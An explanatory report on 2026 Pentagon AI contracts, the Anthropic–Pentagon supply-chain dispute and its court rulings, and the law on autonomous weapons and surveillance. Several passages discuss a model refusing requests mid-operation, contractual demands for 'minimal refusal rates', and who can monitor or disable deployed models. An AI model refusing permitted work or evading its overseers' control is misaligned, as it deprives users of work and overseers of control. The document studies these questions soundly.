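OpenAI also relies on its control over the technology, and says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and will not supply a version without them. The Pentagon had sought "minimal refusal rates", according to a clause that Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found in a contract file the government released under the Freedom of Information Act. A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a contract version with the same number as the one in that file.

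OpenAI says the file was an earlier draft, that it rejected the clause and that the Pentagon removed it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the file was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. The request was for final documents only, and nothing in the release was labeled "draft". (Biddle's employer, The Intercept, is suing OpenAI over copyright.) It is uncertain whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause, but the company itself says the Pentagon proposed it. Buyers evidently treat a model's refusals as negotiable, along with price and delivery.

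The amended contract of 27 February also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard because they can watch how the system behaves. According to The Intercept, their work under the contract includes helping government employees install and use the system, including in "warfighting support settings". An engineer could do both jobs, but one assigned to make the system useful to a command may be reluctant to report that command for misusing it.

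### Google, xAI and the rest

Google's classified agreement amends an existing contract, according to a company spokesperson quoted by The Information, which obtained the terms. Reuters could not verify that report, according to its story carried by The Jerusalem Post. The agreement's main limit covers domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and, in the wording PYMNTS gives, also target selection.

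Google's clause also covers software that picks targets, which comes earlier in the kill chain than directing weapons, the subject of OpenAI's clause. But Google's clause does not prohibit anything outright. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, dismissed it as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google must also adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it controls its own. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, so Google either did not get those terms or accepted weaker ones.

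The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that Google listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as its areas of work under the deal. The contract, as reported, does not confine the Pentagon to those tasks. Google can still decline to build something itself. In February 2026 it left a Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Its own engineers would have worked on the swarms had it stayed. Under the classified agreement, government staff could use Gemini to help write similar code, and Google would have no contractual right to object if the work was lawful.

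SpaceX has published no limits for Grok on classified networks. Annett and Giordano, writing for the Pentagon's National Defense University, say Hegseth announced a plan at SpaceX to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Almost nothing is public about the other five companies' terms. Oracle (2026) repeats the phrase "for lawful use" without elaborating. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one contractor, which it does not name, said its agreement required human oversight "in certain situations".

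### Who judges a breach

None of the published wording specifies who decides whether a use is allowed. OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the government violated it, but it would first have to discover the violation and then show that the use fell outside a clause that defers to Pentagon policy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that interpreting the law is not OpenAI's job, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal. thezvi could not reconcile the two positions.

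Google's clause depends on whether human oversight is "appropriate", but the reported text does not assign that judgement to anyone. Since Google cannot veto lawful decisions, the officers and government lawyers who plan an operation will make that judgement in practice. A company that disagreed could complain, sue or withdraw, probably after the operation.

OpenAI's contract may contain a better procedure. The February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but those companies' agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, may contain one.

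### What the announcements leave out

A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth dated 6 July shows how little even a member of Congress could learn from the 1 May announcement (Warren 2026). Warren requested the full contracts and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's contract had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered other companies narrower language that it denied to Anthropic. If it had, that would suggest the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic in particular than to limits in general.

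Announcements are also a poor guide to when use of a model begins. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's general AI portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived there on 31 August. When the Pentagon reports on use, it counts people and prompts. More than 1.3 million staff had used the portal by May, but that figure does not distinguish between uses such as correcting a leave request and checking a list of targets.

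### One request, link by link

Suppose an intelligence officer at a US command opens the Maven Smart System on a classified network and asks Claude to summarise a week of reports about a missile site. Under the arrangement announced in November 2024, the request passes through Palantir's software to a copy of Claude on Amazon's cloud, and the answer returns the same way. The entries for Anthropic are based largely on court findings. Those for Amazon and Palantir are partly inferred from how such hosting normally works, because their contracts are secret.

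| Link | Contract | Logs | Policy | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer | With Palantir; also directly with the Pentagon since July 2025 | Cannot see them | Its Usage Policy, less any exceptions it has granted | None; it can only end its contracts |
| Amazon, cloud host | With Palantir or the government | Runs the machines, but probably may not read the content | Its own cloud terms | Could stop the service, probably in breach of its own contract |
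| Palantir, contractor | Supplies Maven to the Pentagon | Probably, where the Pentagon permits | Has to pass on Anthropic's terms | Could remove Claude from its platform |
| Pentagon, user | Is the customer | Yes | The law, its own directives and whatever limits it has signed | Yes |

Accounts of Anthropic's position conflict. According to thezvi, Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests, and Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. thezvi therefore disputes OpenAI's claim to have the stronger safeguards. The federal court's contrary findings deserve more weight because they rest on evidence that both sides could contest. Both accounts could be partly right if on-site engineers saw some requests with the customer's permission. In that case, the Pentagon could end the arrangement by removing the engineers.

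Amazon has the most direct physical control over the model but little reason to use that control to enforce Anthropic's policy. Since May 2026 it has had its own agreement with the Pentagon for "lawful operational use". If the officer's next request was lawful but broke Anthropic's policy, and Amazon blocked it, Amazon would be enforcing a stricter rule than the one it had accepted for itself. Palantir is in a similar position, because Maven is its product and the Pentagon is its customer.

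So Anthropic's limits depend on the Pentagon to follow them and to report its own breaches. The Pentagon can also stop using Claude without anyone's permission, but doing so has been slow. Claude was its main model on classified networks and was deeply integrated into Maven, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Officials began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with 25 "power users" in early March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon was still using Claude in late April and had still not chosen a replacement in June.

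## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute in the court record

Anthropic sued the Pentagon over the supply chain risk designation. The lawsuits made public much that is normally secret in military contracting, including private emails, sworn declarations and the Pentagon's internal risk memo. Two federal courts have ruled, with opposite results. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold a parallel order that excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

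### Two limits and three months of emails

Anthropic and the Pentagon began talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. By January 2026, according to Judge Lin's order, its policy for Pentagon users permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. That policy was looser than the exceptions Anthropic had announced in 2024, which still prohibited malicious cyber operations.

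The company kept two limits, on "lethal autonomous warfare" (the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons) and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails came out in court on 30 June, according to The Next Web. Amodei argued mostly from what he knew of the product. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He also wrote that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended when used for surveillance, and that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". On 15 January he detailed the proposed limits and said they came from Anthropic's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".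 He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael wanted Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". One of his emails mentioned "the threat environment", but Judge Lin found nothing in the record that questioned Anthropic's trustworthiness until the dispute reached the press in January and February. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and gave an interview to the New York Times. Newspapers quoted people familiar with the talks and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's remark that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

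### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and described the meeting in a sworn declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

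He also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to provide Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree to them.

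At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred even a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

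Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, dates the order to 6 March. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

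### The Pentagon's case

Michael's memo describes how a "potentially manageable" negotiation became "an unacceptable national security threat". In Michael's account, Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", used the talks for publicity and became hostile in the press. Finally, according to the memo, the company's leadership questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, although its contract with the Pentagon's main contractor clearly permitted that use.

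In later declarations, Michael explained two of these complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. The complaint about operations concerned a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a supplier of military software.

The telephone call is the more serious problem. Suppose Claude helped run a warship's defences and a dozen fast boats approached. Anthropic's limit would not apply if the crew had time to approve each shot, but it might if they didn't, and the captain would then have no time to call Anthropic and ask. A limit that looks clear in a contract can be unclear in particular cases, and in combat somebody has to decide at once whether it applies.

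The Pentagon also worried about the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles it calls a constitution, and Amodei has described the result as an "identity, character, values, and personality". Nobody can inspect a model's parameters and list everything it will refuse. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, so the model could refuse a request in a way testing never revealed, while a unit was depending on the answer. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an over-constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

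The government argued that, whatever a signed contract allowed, Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" build its own moral and policy judgements into a future version of Claude. It also argued that ending its own contracts with Anthropic would not address the risk from Claude supplied under subcontracts.

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

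The government weakened its case by changing its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of model updates. The government later told Judge Lin's court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic answered the claim about a shutdown with a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, that version does not change, and Anthropic has no kill switch or other access to it. Updating Claude means installing a newly trained model. The cloud providers and the Pentagon first test the new model themselves, using prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to approve it. The Pentagon said it was auditing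 the Anthropic software already on its systems for malicious changes but did not claim to have found any.

Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use questioned in the executive's remark. The record does not establish whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, that it was moral, or that Claude could do the job.

Anthropic's claim about reliability is narrower than a moral objection to autonomous weapons. The company argues that today's models make mistakes their developers cannot fully predict, and that these mistakes matter more when no person checks the result. If the Pentagon's testing can miss a rare refusal, it can also miss a rare error, such as mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. This weakens one reply the Pentagon could make, that it tests the models and can judge for itself. The Pentagon's point about opaque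 models therefore supports Anthropic's caution about autonomous weapons at least as much as it supports distrust of Anthropic.

Anthropic limits surveillance uses partly because, Reuters reports, it considers domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Better models might one day remove the company's objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make mass surveillance easier without protecting those rights.

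The two courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that says its model is not reliable enough for certain uses, without deciding whether Claude was reliable enough for either use.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws with similar purposes. Congress passed one in 2010 because it feared that the global technology trade would let hostile suppliers slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to federal agencies generally. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon used this rarely invoked act instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

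| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating information technology |
| Findings the Secretary must make in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
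| Notice to the supplier | Not required beforehand by the law itself | Required beforehand, with a chance to respond, unless there is an urgent security need |
| Court that hears a challenge | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Outcome so far | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 |

The 2018 law gives a supplier 60 days to challenge an exclusion in the D.C. Circuit and bars every other court from reviewing it. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March. Judge Lin reviewed the President's order, Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic and the designation under the 2010 law, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

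### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found mainly that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

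Judge Lin relied largely on officials' own writing to assess motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years. In that time, the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and had raised no supply chain concern.

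She also found that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential, Michael had kept negotiating after writing his memo, and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The interest in Mythos is weak evidence on its own, since a product can be both valuable and risky. It is harder to explain why Hegseth would consider forcing a suspected saboteur to supply software for military use.

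Under the due process ruling, the government must give a domestic company notice and a chance to reply before publicly branding it a security risk and barring it from federal work, unless the matter is urgent. Judge Lin found no urgency. She thought a hearing would have mattered, because the main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could readily have explained that it had no such access.

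She held that the designation also broke the 2010 law. In her reading, that law is about covert acts such as hidden code, and a supplier that openly argues over contract terms is not an "adversary". Hegseth had stated that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one while he was the Pentagon's negotiator.

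The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no final action. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means, a right Anthropic had never contested.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

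In the September decision, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. The D.C. Circuit gave two main reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks, and these had more than once blocked work that government users requested. The Pentagon was also unsure that Claude would perform as needed, because a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation then under way.

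Both reasons look weaker beside the facts in Judge Lin's order. The refusals that the government stressed in her court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov. As her order describes it, the operational dispute amounted to one executive's question and an assurance from Amodei. However, the majority did not need to find that Anthropic had done anything wrong, because it asked whether the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Claude might fail it.

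The majority rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It found the process fair because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then let the company contest them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

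Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Since that was the majority's position, the summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake.

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because "any person" covers more people than "an adversary", and "manipulate" can describe more conduct than "subvert". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier doubts that Congress meant the 2018 law to reach so far. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words give a different picture of the threats it had in mind. The technology trade association CCIA called the result "troubling" because it lets more conduct count as a supply chain risk.

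The disagreement over free speech is harder to reconcile because it depends on what the Pentagon would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly. The meeting of 24 February supports the majority's view, since Hegseth threatened the designation there over the refusal of a contract term, two days before Amodei's public refusal, though after Amodei's essay and interview. Judge Lin's view fits the memo better, because Michael wrote that Anthropic's conduct in the press had increased the risk. It also fits the President's order and the ban on commerce, which went far beyond what was needed to protect military software. Perhaps the refusal would have led to some exclusion anyway, and the publicity made the punishment broader.

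### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth did not give the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Judge Lin's ruling.

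The court had not announced a decision on the rehearing request by mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels on such questions.

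The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force while the request for rehearing is pending. Such a request normally delays the formal mandate that puts an appeals court's judgment into effect, but the delay makes little difference here because the court never suspended the exclusion and its judgment leaves it in place. The 180 days for removing Claude ran out at the beginning of September, before the ruling.

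Judge Lin's decision protects Anthropic from the wider measures, so civilian agencies may use Claude and defence contractors may use it for work unconnected with the Pentagon. But her court has no power over the 2018 law, so she could not restore Anthropic's place in the military supply chain.

### The price of the refusal

Anthropic estimated in March that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government responded with reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. Anthropic's estimate also needs some caution, because the company had to prove harm and because the estimate is based on a ban on business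 with defence contractors that no longer stands.

Some smaller losses are better documented. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about being associated with it. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law does not require a contractor that uses Claude only to draft job advertisements to drop it, but doing so may be cheaper than proving that none of Claude's output reaches a military project.

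In return, Anthropic avoided being associated with two uses of AI. Judge Lin's order records no instance of either limit stopping the Pentagon from doing something, and other companies soon agreed to supply models for any lawful use. Anthropic's refusal may have had effects that a court file would not show, such as giving OpenAI a reason to ask for its own limits.

Other developers cannot safely predict from this case how the Pentagon would treat them, because it is the only refusal to study and the effect of Anthropic's limits cannot be separated from that of the publicity and politics. Anthropic was the Pentagon's main supplier of models on classified networks, its chief executive had publicly criticised the government's approach to AI, and the President called it a "radical left, woke company". A smaller company that refused in private might only lose the contract. OpenAI accepted "all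 lawful purposes", kept some conditional limits and received no designation, which suggests that the Pentagon objected less to limits themselves than to a supplier refusing its central term.

Anthropic could not enforce its limits on military systems because it lacked access to them, but that lack of access also helped it win before Judge Lin. A developer that could shut off its model, or that ran its own classifiers on military requests as OpenAI says it does, would have more control but would find it harder to answer Michael's original fear that a model might be shut down during an operation. Even trained refusals now carry some legal risk, because the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's past refusals among the grounds for excluding it.

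## What "any lawful use" permits and who should set the limits

Under an "any lawful use" contract, the developer's usage policy does not apply, and the remaining limits come from Pentagon policy, the law of armed conflict and US surveillance law. None of these contains either of the two limits Anthropic sought. The Pentagon permits weapons that choose their own targets if senior officials approve them, and US law places few limits on how agencies analyse personal data they have bought.

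### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone activates it. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

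A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a particular model of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes an unclear case. Drones take off to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted the tanks one by one.

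Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In practice, the Pentagon has to test the weapons realistically, train their operators, and provide controls the operators can understand. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions.

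Under the directive, a commander can exercise the required judgement beforehand by setting limits on the attack, and nobody has to approve each target or stay in constant control. OpenAI's July principles allow much the same. The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances. The directive also asks the Pentagon to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. That does not require the safest possible weapon, so a model with a known error rate could pass.

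The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out when the 2012 version was in force. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The policy's main restraint is a senior review, which applies to only some weapons.

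| Use | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| A drone flies into a truck that its operator picked | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| A ship's guns shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop them | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| A drone finds and jams enemy radios by itself | Autonomous, but exempt because the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Drones search an area and attack any missile launcher they find | Autonomous; senior review before development and again before fielding |
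| Software attacks an enemy computer network | Outside the directive |
| A language model ranks targets for an officer | Probably outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems |

Three officials must approve a reviewed weapon before development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research post. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Replacing its AI model with a newly trained one might be such a change.

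The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of these four officials asks. The waiver does not cover the human-judgement standard or the separate requirement for a legal review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that US forces do not currently deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons. It found no reports of any, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision "an inadequate response" to the legal and ethical problems of such weapons.

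The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The order does not specify whether the update should tighten or loosen the rules.

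The same memorandum is much clearer about suppliers. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. Read literally, this would forbid developers from running classifiers that block military requests, a safeguard OpenAI says it has. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

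### The law of armed conflict and the EU exclusion

The law of armed conflict, which the Pentagon calls the law of war, binds US forces whatever their contracts or directives allow. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. No rule expressly requires a person, rather than a machine, to pick the target. An autonomous attack on a tank column in empty desert could be lawful, and a strike could be a war crime even if a general approved it in person.

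The directive requires lawyers to review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the Pentagon intends to buy or modify. They check it against domestic and international law, "in particular, the law of war". Such a review can establish that a weapon is capable of lawful use, but not that each later attack will be lawful, because that depends on who is near the target at the time of the attack.

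A single review is less informative for an AI system, because a model may work well in one setting and badly in another. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They propose stricter oversight for any system that relies on machine learning and helps decide on lethal force, even if it only advises. Their proposal would cover a language model that ranks targets, though the directive probably doesn't. They also point out that no binding standards govern how armed forces design, validate or deploy such systems.

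A treaty could impose some limits. The United Nations set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement on fully autonomous weapons, but in July 2026 states still disagreed about how to define these weapons, according to Just Security.

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed general law on AI, excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company (Article 2(3)). According to its preamble, this is because EU treaties leave national security to member states and international law is the better framework for lethal force. A developer that also sells the same system to civilians must meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product, but these do not restrict how an army uses the system. The French armed forces' use of Mistral's models therefore depends on French law, the law of armed conflict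 and the contract, much as the Pentagon's use of Claude depends on their American equivalents.

### Surveillance law and purchased data

US surveillance law focuses on how the government obtains information. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a special court's approval for wiretaps inside the United States. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company.

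An agency can often avoid these requirements by buying data. Phone apps and websites record people's locations, browsing and spending, and brokers sell the records to anyone who pays. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies have internal rules on collecting and keeping information about Americans, which restrict such purchases but don't ban them.

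For years the volume of the data gave people some protection because analysts could not combine millions of scattered records. A language model can help combine them into a picture of each person's life. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, considers it "perfectly legal" for the government to acquire such data in bulk and analyse it with AI. That is a little too confident, since the Supreme Court has not ruled on purchased data and could extend *Carpenter* to it. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, says more cautiously that existing law leaves gaps, some of them "open to contested interpretation". Until a court or Congress closes those gaps, agencies can treat the practice as lawful.

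Anthropic asked the Pentagon for a clause against bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. President Trump's June memorandum forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so it does not add the protection Anthropic sought. It also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, dismissed the memorandum's passages on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

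### Whether the two limits are already law

A company's own limits can add to a contract that allows only lawful uses, because each of them also forbids something that is probably lawful. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers the objection that such limits are redundant because the contract already excludes illegal surveillance and illegal attacks.

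Suppose Claude directs a group of drones that searches a stretch of uninhabited desert for six hours and attacks any enemy missile launcher it finds. No officer approves the individual attacks. If the weapon had passed its legal review and the required officials had approved it twice, this would comply with the directive and could comply with the law of armed conflict. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would forbid it. By the Pentagon's definition, fully autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. The Internet Governance Project, however, says that fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist, which would make Anthropic's limit hypothetical.

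Suppose the Pentagon buys the location histories of several million phones that have passed near its bases. It asks Claude to look for spies by working out where each owner lives and works and whom they regularly meet. Most of the owners are Americans whom nobody suspects of anything. This is probably lawful if the Pentagon follows its internal rules, but Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance of Americans would forbid it. If the owners were foreigners, neither Anthropic's limit nor OpenAI's would protect them, and Rosen notes that this has long worried US allies.

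The limits overlap with the law. Wiretapping Americans without the necessary court order is illegal, and so is using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. In those cases, a company's limit gives it a contractual claim over conduct that is already prohibited. Alexander thinks this claim matters because he does not expect this administration to obey the law, and because secrecy would prevent Anthropic from challenging an illegal order in court. But, as he concedes in a footnote, secrecy would obstruct a breach-of-contract lawsuit just as much.

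### Who should decide

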